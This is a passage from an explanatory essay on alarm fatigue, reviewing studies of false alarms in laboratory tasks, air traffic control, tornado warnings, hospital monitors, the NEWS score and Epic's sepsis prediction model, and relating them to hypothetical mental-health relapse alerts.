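Alert systems also change what people do when there is no alert. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert comes, from reliance, the tendency not to act without one. The nurse is complying if she phones Nora after an alert, and relying on the system if she skips a routine call because there has been no alert.

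In Meyer's original account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Compliance should follow the PPV, and reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences not followed by an event. The NPV is 98.1% for System A and 97.4% for System B, but 96% of all windows pass without a relapse. The nurse therefore learns very little from silence beyond the base rate, and she has almost no more reason to rely on System A than on System B, although System B misses twice as many relapses.

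Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had an alarm that was always right, and some had an alarm that made 32 errors, either all false alarms or all misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

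| Aid | Alarms sounded | Average time to report a failure | Time when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.82 s | n/a |
| Always right | 40 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

As Meyer's account predicts, misses did not slow the response to true alarms. False alarms slowed it about fourfold, and students whose aid was prone to false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. They seem to have checked the gauge before responding, so false alarms caused delay more than neglect. Delay could do as much harm as neglect when a relapse alert gives little lead time.

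The false alarms affected reliance too. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect one even while the alarm was silent, probably because they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and that people who notice many errors stop trusting the system altogether. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that frequent alarms are distracting. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded nine times as often as the miss-prone one. Each group had only about eight students, too few to show which explanation is right.

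Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, everyone relied on the system's silence when the NPV was high, regardless of how many false alarms there had been. Misses had a stronger effect. Once students could check, a fall in NPV from 98% to 93% raised the share of silences they checked from almost none to about 40%.

An online experiment that Nautilus describes, by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, found drawbacks to both false alarms and misses. Participants used seasonal forecasts to decide how much to spend on protection from extreme weather. They spent less when the forecasts were prone to false alarms than when they were more accurate. When the forecasts were prone to misses, participants spent more, whether or not there was a warning.

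Some distrust of a relapse warning system when it sends no alert may be healthy, since it would keep Nora watching her own sleep. A high alert threshold is dangerous if she instead relies on her phone and stops watching, because a missed relapse could then go unnoticed for longer than it would have with no system.

### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

The cry-wolf effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. A companion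 paper by Wickens and colleagues on five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no link between the rate of false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close.

An unanswered alert is weak evidence of alarm fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

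Wickens and colleagues noticed that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the same traffic on radar, so the alert was seldom their only information. Nora's nurse has nothing like radar between appointments. Relapse alerts may also be wrong far more often than 45% of the time. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case, a West African system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Controllers' ability to cope with roughly as many false alerts as true ones is weak evidence of how people would cope with that rate.

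About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, so their reliability is closer to that of relapse alerts. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). They estimated that tornadoes kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio is one standard deviation higher.

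Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and it did not correlate with what they believed the ratio to be. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

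Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which matter most, but never observed whether people ignored the warnings. Places where storms are hard to forecast could have both more false alarms and later warnings, and the late warnings, rather than the false alarms, might have caused the deaths. Lim and colleagues surveyed people about their behaviour, and what people report may differ from what they do during a warning. Even so, their survey is evidence against any simple model in which people keep count of false alarms and respond accordingly, because the residents had evidently not kept count.

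American forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the result is fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. IDA, an American research institute, found that the National Weather Service had met its goal for reducing false alarms in nine of 12 years but had fallen short on detection and lead time. A mental health service that raised its threshold to protect trust could likewise expect to miss more relapses and have less time to respond to those it detected.

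### What makes a false alarm tolerable

People usually keep responding to warnings if they understand why an alarm was false, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), although they act less over time on warnings with a high false alarm ratio. When a tornado passes five miles away, residents may trust the warning more if they know how close it came, or stop trusting it if they don't.

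Relapse alerts also have near misses, such as an episode that stops just short of hypomania, and Nora may think those alerts were right. If an alert gave its reason, such as six nights of five hours' sleep, she could also recognise when a work deadline had caused a false one, which she couldn't do from a risk score alone. Nora's count of false alerts could therefore differ widely from a researcher's, and hers is more likely to determine whether she responds.

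In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), the researcher Trujillo-Falcón attributes warning fatigue less to how often warnings come than to how repetitive or ineffective they are.

Telling people how reliable an alarm is does not always stop them from ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues gave students the exact figures, and many still ignored the alarms. The figures may even have encouraged this. In the first experiment, 35 of 56 students responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none, a far higher proportion than the 10% or so in Bliss's study. Information about the particular alarm is more useful than an overall average. Manzey and colleagues recommend considering alarms that indicate how likely the event is, which improve decisions when people have no other information. An alert that distinguished a 40% risk from an 8% risk would give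 a nurse a reason to phone the higher-risk patient first.

### Warnings about one's own mind

None of these experiments resembles months of warnings about a person's own mental state. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students made 200 decisions in less than half an hour. With System A, Nora would have a false alarm about once every 12 weeks, so ten of them would take more than two years. She might forget each one before the next, or remember them all because they frightened her. Her nurse's situation is more like the students', but the nurse's 142 alerts a year from 30 patients are still fewer than the decisions each student made in one session.

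The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment also learned quickly what each error looked like, because the screen flashed green or red after every trial. Nora often gets no such feedback, so her trust could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the system's accuracy.

Checking alerts did the most to keep people responding in the laboratory, but it is also less dependable here. The students could check against a display that was always right, whereas Nora has to judge her own state. If she is becoming manic, she may feel wonderful and dismiss a correct alert as another false one. The nurse's call has the same weakness, because it depends largely on what Nora tells the nurse.

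Unlike a false alarm about a gauge, an alert about Nora's sleep could change what it measures, because worry could keep her awake. False alarms in real life suggest how long such worry can last. UCI News reported that when Hawaii's authorities mistakenly announced an incoming missile in 2018, anxiety on Twitter persisted after officials had corrected the error. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, sirens falsely signalled a dam failure eight times in four years. One resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted the siren and would wait to find out whether the emergency was real. She also leaves town every Wednesday, when the operators test the siren, because she cannot bear the sound. Someone in Nora's position could likewise come to ignore the alerts and still dread them.

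## What hospital studies of alarm fatigue measured

In Manzey and colleagues' study, students kept responding to unreliable alarms when they could check them, and a hospital nurse can usually check an alarm by walking into the room. Researchers have counted hospital alarms thoroughly but have timed nurses' responses much less often, and those timings conflict.

### Counting alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care in San Francisco over 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. One patient averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because the patient's heart rate hovered around 130 to 135 and nobody raised the hospital's default upper limit of 130.

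Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. A single patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms, so the figure partly reflects one unusual case. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

Many correct alarms needed no response. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were correct. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. A unit that switched this alarm off would avoid thousands of alarms that needed no response, but it would also lose those 12.

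Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) reviewed 24 observational studies in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*. The share of alarms that needed attention or treatment ranged from less than 1% to 36%, and was generally higher on adult wards than in intensive care.

The best-known figures on harm come from the Joint Commission, an American body that accredits hospitals. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) put the share of alarms that need no clinical intervention at 85% to 99%. The Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. A Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

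Contributing factors in the 98 events included alarms that staff had wrongly turned off (36), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30) and alarms that were inaudible in some areas (25). Alarm fatigue may explain why staff turn an alarm off, but not why an alarm is inaudible, so the death counts don't measure deaths from alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it. It also warns that most reporting is voluntary and that the data can't show how often such events occur.

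Even a perfect count of false alarms would not show that they make nurses slower. For that, someone has to time the nurses.

### Timing nurses on video

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They recorded for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in each room. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. Reviewers watched the video to decide whether each alarm was actionable, meaning it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

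Bonafide and colleagues analysed 647 potentially critical alarms, all of which began when no clinician was in the room. They measured response time from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. For each alarm, they also counted the same patient's nonactionable alarms over the preceding two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the preceding two hours | Intensive care: modelled time (observed median) | Ward: modelled time (observed median) |
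|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 min (1.6) | 7.7 min (9.8) |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min (6.3) | 11.5 min (11.6) |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min (16.0) | 15.6 min (8.3) |

The modelled response times rise steadily in both intensive care and the ward, but the observed ward median was lowest after 80 or more alarms. The increase on the ward came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more alarms, a quarter of ward alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest alarms. The bottom row of the table is also based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

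Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. A nurse busy with a sicker child will be slow to reach another, however much she trusts the monitor. A nurse who has just seen that a restless baby is doing well may reasonably finish what she is doing before she answers his next alarm. A loose sensor keeps alarming until someone fixes it, so one long absence could also account for many of the slow responses. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of the filming.

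The team then ran a larger study with 38 nurses and 100 patients, this time adjusting for such factors. The association disappeared. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), exposure to nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other things did:

- Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, and those with more than two took 10.6.
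- They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 if not.
- They took 11.7 minutes when family members were in the room and 6.3 when they weren't.

*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, found that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and that nurses answered those 50 in under a minute on average. The nurses seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered. If so, the long average response time mostly reflects alarms that could wait. Fifty alarms from one unit can't prove that nurses rarely miss an emergency, but the larger study is better evidence than the smaller one, and it suggests that response times depended on staffing and judgement rather than on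 accumulated false alarms.

Studies of adults also show small effects. Paine and colleagues describe one on a surgical ward, where nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms made no measurable difference. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and 128 extra alarms an hour added one second to that. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff under pressure apparently let the less serious alarms wait, as a manager would want. These times show when staff confirmed an alarm, which doesn't always mean they looked at the patient.

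Research on wearable monitors is less reassuring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. In some hospitals, staff had ignored alerts or turned them off because earlier experience had exhausted them. Studies that measure response times could miss the worst cases, because there is no response to time when a monitor has been switched off.

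### Why an override is not always an error

Computer alerts are easier to study because the health record shows whether a clinician accepted or overrode each one. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of prescribing alerts. In their own data from primary care, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, tests and other routine care, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received nearly 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

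An override rate means little without a count of how many alerts should have been accepted. A nurse with perfect judgement would override 75% of System B's alerts and 92% of System A's. A prescriber may override a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or because a blood test is already arranged. Such information is often missing from the parts of the record that the software can read. Among the new reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed, the only one that clinicians accepted less over time was for flu vaccination in older people, probably because more and more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

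Timing matters too, because an alert that interrupts one task might be welcome an hour later. Most of these reminders appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they open a chart with a specific goal, so an alert about something else isn't a priority at that moment.

Some overrides cause harm, including deaths, when a clinician dismisses important information along with the rest. Repeated alerts may make this more likely. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. When clinicians overrode a drug warning the first time, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. The records don't show whether they did this out of habit or because their first decision was sound and the repeats gave no reason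 to change it.

Changes in the override rate can also mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' overrides fell from 93% to 86% after it withdrew irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists had overridden 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. A fall in acceptance of the same alert over time is better evidence of fatigue. In another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

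### What reduced the number of alarms

Hospitals have cut alarms in several ways. They have set wider limits, so that a reading must be further from normal to trigger an alarm, and added short delays, so that a brief change triggers nothing. They have also replaced electrodes daily and tailored settings to the patient. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such changes, including these five:

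| Setting and change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery room, randomised trial: oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, compared with 2% |
| Children's ward: wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes, earlier end to monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient-day | No missed acute deterioration |
| Cardiac unit: wider limits and new priority levels for alarms | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
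| Cardiac and progressive care units: daily electrode changes only | 46% fewer per bed per day | Not measured |
| General ward: oxygen monitoring for everyone, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient-day afterwards, no earlier count | Rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

The recovery-room trial gives the clearest evidence because it changed one thing and assigned patients at random. It was also the only study in which fewer alarms had a drawback, as more patients' oxygen stayed low. This illustrates the trade-off between specificity and sensitivity. A 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms, but staff would have learned later of sudden, severe falls in oxygen. On the general ward, where patients seemed to do better, the hospital had also begun monitoring every patient. That extra monitoring, rather than the small number of alarms, may have prevented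 the emergencies.

Some alarms can be removed without losing useful information. Drew and colleagues found that in 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven available recordings clearly showed a heartbeat. Software that used all seven could have suppressed those alarms without missing anyone whose heart had stopped. Drew and colleagues also suggest that monitors sound an alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for years, only when it starts or stops. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation set off 15,296 alarms for it. Ancker and colleagues similarly recommend removing repeated alerts for the same patient, although they did not test this.

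Only five of the eight studies measured safety, and newer research has a similar gap. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of nine intensive care studies, found fewer alarms and less reported fatigue but hardly any direct measurements of patient outcomes.

One recent trial, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025), did measure an outcome. It studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Wards that had used these alarms heavily were randomised to cut back, stop or carry on as usual. Cutting back was non-inferior for falls, meaning that any increase was within a margin the researchers had set as acceptable. The result for stopping was uncertain. Hospitals can therefore remove some alarms without measurable harm, at least where the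 alarms may not have prevented much.

A London trial, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025), has a design that would suit a study of relapse alerts. The protocol calls for 200 patients on surgical wards to wear the same monitor, but only a randomly chosen group's readings will generate alerts. Because both groups wear the monitor, a difference in their outcomes would probably be due to the alerts.

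AI can also screen readings before they reach a nurse. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes Sentinel, an AI agent that uses 21 tools to look up a patient's history before judging how urgent a reading taken at home is. On past data, it was more sensitive to deterioration than individual clinicians who worked from prepared summaries. At $0.34 per reading, screening 30 patients once a day would cost about $3,700 a year, which is low enough to make screening every reading practical. But because the test used past data, it can't show whether nurses would respond better to the alerts that remain.

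Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026), in *Veritas-RPM*, tested a different filter on 98 simulated false alerts, and it suppressed 82 of them. The test included no real emergencies, so a filter that suppressed everything would have scored 98 out of 98. Misro and colleagues also state that 74% to 99% of remote monitoring alerts in Britain's National Health Service are false, but the studies they cite for that range are about hospital monitors. For heart implants that transmit from home, they cite a figure of about 60%.

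### Bedside alarms and relapse alerts

Applying hospital figures to relapse is just as risky. One intensive care bed in San Francisco produced more audible alarms in a day (187) than System A would send about all 30 of the nurse's patients in a year (142). Bonafide and colleagues placed nurses in their highest group if they had received 80 or more false alarms in two hours. At System A's rate, the nurse would need about seven months to receive 80. If she stops responding, the number of alarms is unlikely to be the reason.

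A bedside alarm mostly concerns the patient's current condition, and a nurse can find out in seconds whether it was right by looking at the patient and the sensor. With hundreds of alarms a week, she can also learn which kinds to take seriously, which may be how the nurses in Philadelphia reached the important ones so quickly. A call to Nora takes half an hour, and the nurse may not know for four weeks whether the alert was correct. System A would give the nurse 11 correct alerts a year to learn from. Hospital scores that predict deterioration hours ahead, such as NEWS and sepsis models, are more similar to relapse alerts than bedside alarms are.

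The hospital remedies also don't fully carry over to relapse warnings. Many false bedside alarms come from measurement errors, which better sensors or software can fix. Nora's phone may measure her sleep perfectly and still give a false alarm, because most weeks of short sleep don't end in mania. Delaying an alarm by 15 seconds is enough to ignore a brief dip in oxygen, but ignoring a brief run of bad sleep might take three nights. If mania can follow the day after a drop in sleep, as in one of the studies of early warning signs, a three-night delay could mean the warning comes too late.

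The consequences of ignoring an alert also differ. A nurse who ignored an alarm on the children's ward would usually be back within the hour for some other reason, but if Nora's nurse ignores an alert, perhaps nobody will check on Nora until her next appointment.

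## How NEWS and sepsis alerts were validated in hospitals

British nurses use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to identify patients who may become critically ill within a day. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a health records company, to predict sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Researchers have tested both on hundreds of thousands of records. AUROCs for the current version of Epic's model range from 0.62 to 0.94, depending on the patients studied, the definition of sepsis and what counted as a prediction.

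### From vital signs to a response

The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, released NEWS in 2012 and updated it as NEWS2 five years later, according to its *Executive summary* (2017). Before NEWS, hospitals used a range of scores with different measurements, points and thresholds.

At each check, a nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient is on oxygen. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points, with more points for readings further from normal, and being on oxygen adds 2. Frank, an invented patient of 71, is in hospital with a chest infection. The bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) give him these points:

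| Measure | Range that scores 0 | Frank's reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 93% | 2 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 114 | 0 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.1–38.0°C | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

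The total determines how often staff check him and who comes to see him, as the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets out:

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine checks continue |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 for any one measure | Hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
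| 5–6 | Hourly | A clinician or team trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer, for example to intensive care |

None of Frank's readings would trigger a review on its own, but together they require an urgent assessment. Suppose a nurse then gives him oxygen and his saturation rises to 95%. He loses one point for the better reading but gains two for being on oxygen, so his score rises to 7 and the emergency team comes.

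NEWS2 also gives 3 points for new confusion and has a second oxygen scale for patients with a type of chronic breathing failure, whose normal saturation is lower. Even at a score of 7, the main response is for a more skilled clinician to examine the patient, and no score is tied to a specific treatment.

### The efficiency curve

*The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2013) tested the original NEWS on 198,755 complete sets of vital signs that staff in one English hospital's medical assessment unit recorded during 35,585 admissions between 2006 and 2008. Smith and colleagues later calculated the score for each set and checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours. One of these events followed 3,149 sets (1.6%).

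NEWS had an AUROC of 0.894 for death, 0.857 for intensive care admission and 0.722 for cardiac arrest, which can happen without any earlier change in vital signs. For the three events combined, its AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.834 for the best of 33 other early warning scores.

A difference of 0.039 is hard to use when planning a ward's staffing, so Smith and colleagues also drew an efficiency curve. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of observation sets that would trigger a response against the share of events those responses would catch. To catch about 75% of events, staff would have to respond to about 17% of NEWS values, compared with about 22% of values on the best rival score. NEWS would therefore require nearly a quarter fewer responses.

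Because nearly all observation sets are event-free, the efficiency curve has almost the same shape as the ROC curve. It is more useful because a manager can read the workload at each threshold from it. A ward that takes 200 sets a day would have to respond to about 34 of them with NEWS, or 44 with the rival score.

The efficiency curve and the base rate together give the PPV. Responding to 17% of these sets would have meant about 34,000 responses, about 2,400 of them before an event. That is a PPV of 7%, slightly lower than System A's. But System A has to flag 36% of four-week windows to catch 70% of relapses, so NEWS catches a larger share of events with less than half as many responses per check.

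The test probably made NEWS look more accurate than it is. NEWS is a lightly modified version of an older score, ViEWS, and Smith's team had adjusted the cut-offs of ViEWS to predict death as well as possible on these same records. They had not tuned it to predict admission to intensive care, so that result is more independent, although doctors decide on intensive care partly by looking at the same vital signs. Smith and colleagues also included patients with orders not to resuscitate them. A score can do well by identifying people who are certain to die, but its purpose, as they acknowledge, is to find people whom treatment could still save.

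### What was wrong with the older studies

Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested such scores and rated all of them at high risk of bias. Their tool is strict, because a study must have a low risk in all four areas (choice of patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis) to be rated low risk overall, but 98% of the studies had a high risk in the analysis area.

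Of the 84 studies that tested a score on new data, fewer than one in five checked calibration, which is whether predicted risks match how often events happen. None of the 95 studies calculated net benefit. Most of the 84 used only one observation set per patient, usually the first, although nurses score patients repeatedly. A quarter included fewer than 35 patients who had the event, although guidance recommends at least 100. Researchers most often handled missing readings by discarding incomplete records.

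Smith and colleagues avoid some of this criticism because they had thousands of events and used every set of observations. But they reported no calibration, and a NEWS total, like Nora's anomaly score, is not a probability. Frank's doctor knows that a 6 is worse than a 4, but not whether a 6 means a 2% or a 10% chance of such an event.

One reasonable defence of NEWS, whatever its exact accuracy, is that staff who change hospitals need no retraining if every hospital uses the same score. Smith and colleagues also expected a single national score to reduce confusion. These benefits would justify choosing one decent score over 33 others, but not assuming that scoring saves lives. Gerry and colleagues cite reviews that found little evidence that early warning scores improve patients' outcomes, and they suggest poor development as one explanation.

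*Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) also lists the reliance on fixed bands of "normal" readings among the score's limitations. A healthy runner with a resting pulse of 48 would get a point at every check.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data in the patient's health record. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

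The Michigan team used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 18% of stays, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV 12%, according to a later summary by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At these rates, about 180 of every 1,000 stays would have an alert, and about 22 of those would involve sepsis. About 44 other stays would involve sepsis but have no alert. An alert only roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, just as an alert from System A only roughly doubles the odds of relapse.

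Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the first model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers excluded predictions made after treatment began.

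Epic replied that the test was hypothetical. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients, that doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher threshold, and that each hospital needed to tune the model before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 septic patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

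It's fair to say that a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of septic patients at a threshold of 6 and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, since the AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. The 183 patients are Epic's best argument, but staff would have had to look into about 7,000 flagged stays to find them, or 38 for each patient. Some hospitals might accept that for a disease as deadly as sepsis, but they would want to know the figure before buying the software.

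The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in the model's alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

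### The revised model

In June 2022, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that hospitals using an updated model had seen fewer false positives and more timely alerts. Unlike the original, Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. A 2025 study that Dutta and colleagues cite found that Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in one emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the original.

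In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested locally trained versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. (Andrew Wong also worked on the 2021 study.) They set the model's threshold in each health system so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV per visit | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
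|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds differ so much that a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Cleveland.

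Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although an alert might have added little for people who were already septic on arrival.

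Dutta and colleagues followed more of the advice in Gerry and colleagues' review than most earlier researchers had. They calculated the sample size in advance, checked calibration and drew decision curves. For more than five months, the model ran silently in nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, storing its scores without showing them to staff. They then compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis:

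| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row used the same patients and software. At the threshold that gave a positive predictive value of 11.4%, the model detected 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.

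Easy cases also raised the AUROC of 0.89 a lot. About two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Among patients it admitted, the AUROC was 0.75. In Henson and colleagues' schizophrenia study, including healthy volunteers made the results much worse by adding false alarms.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got even more divergent results from one set of 31,951 hospital stays. They first gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. When they instead judged scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell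 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

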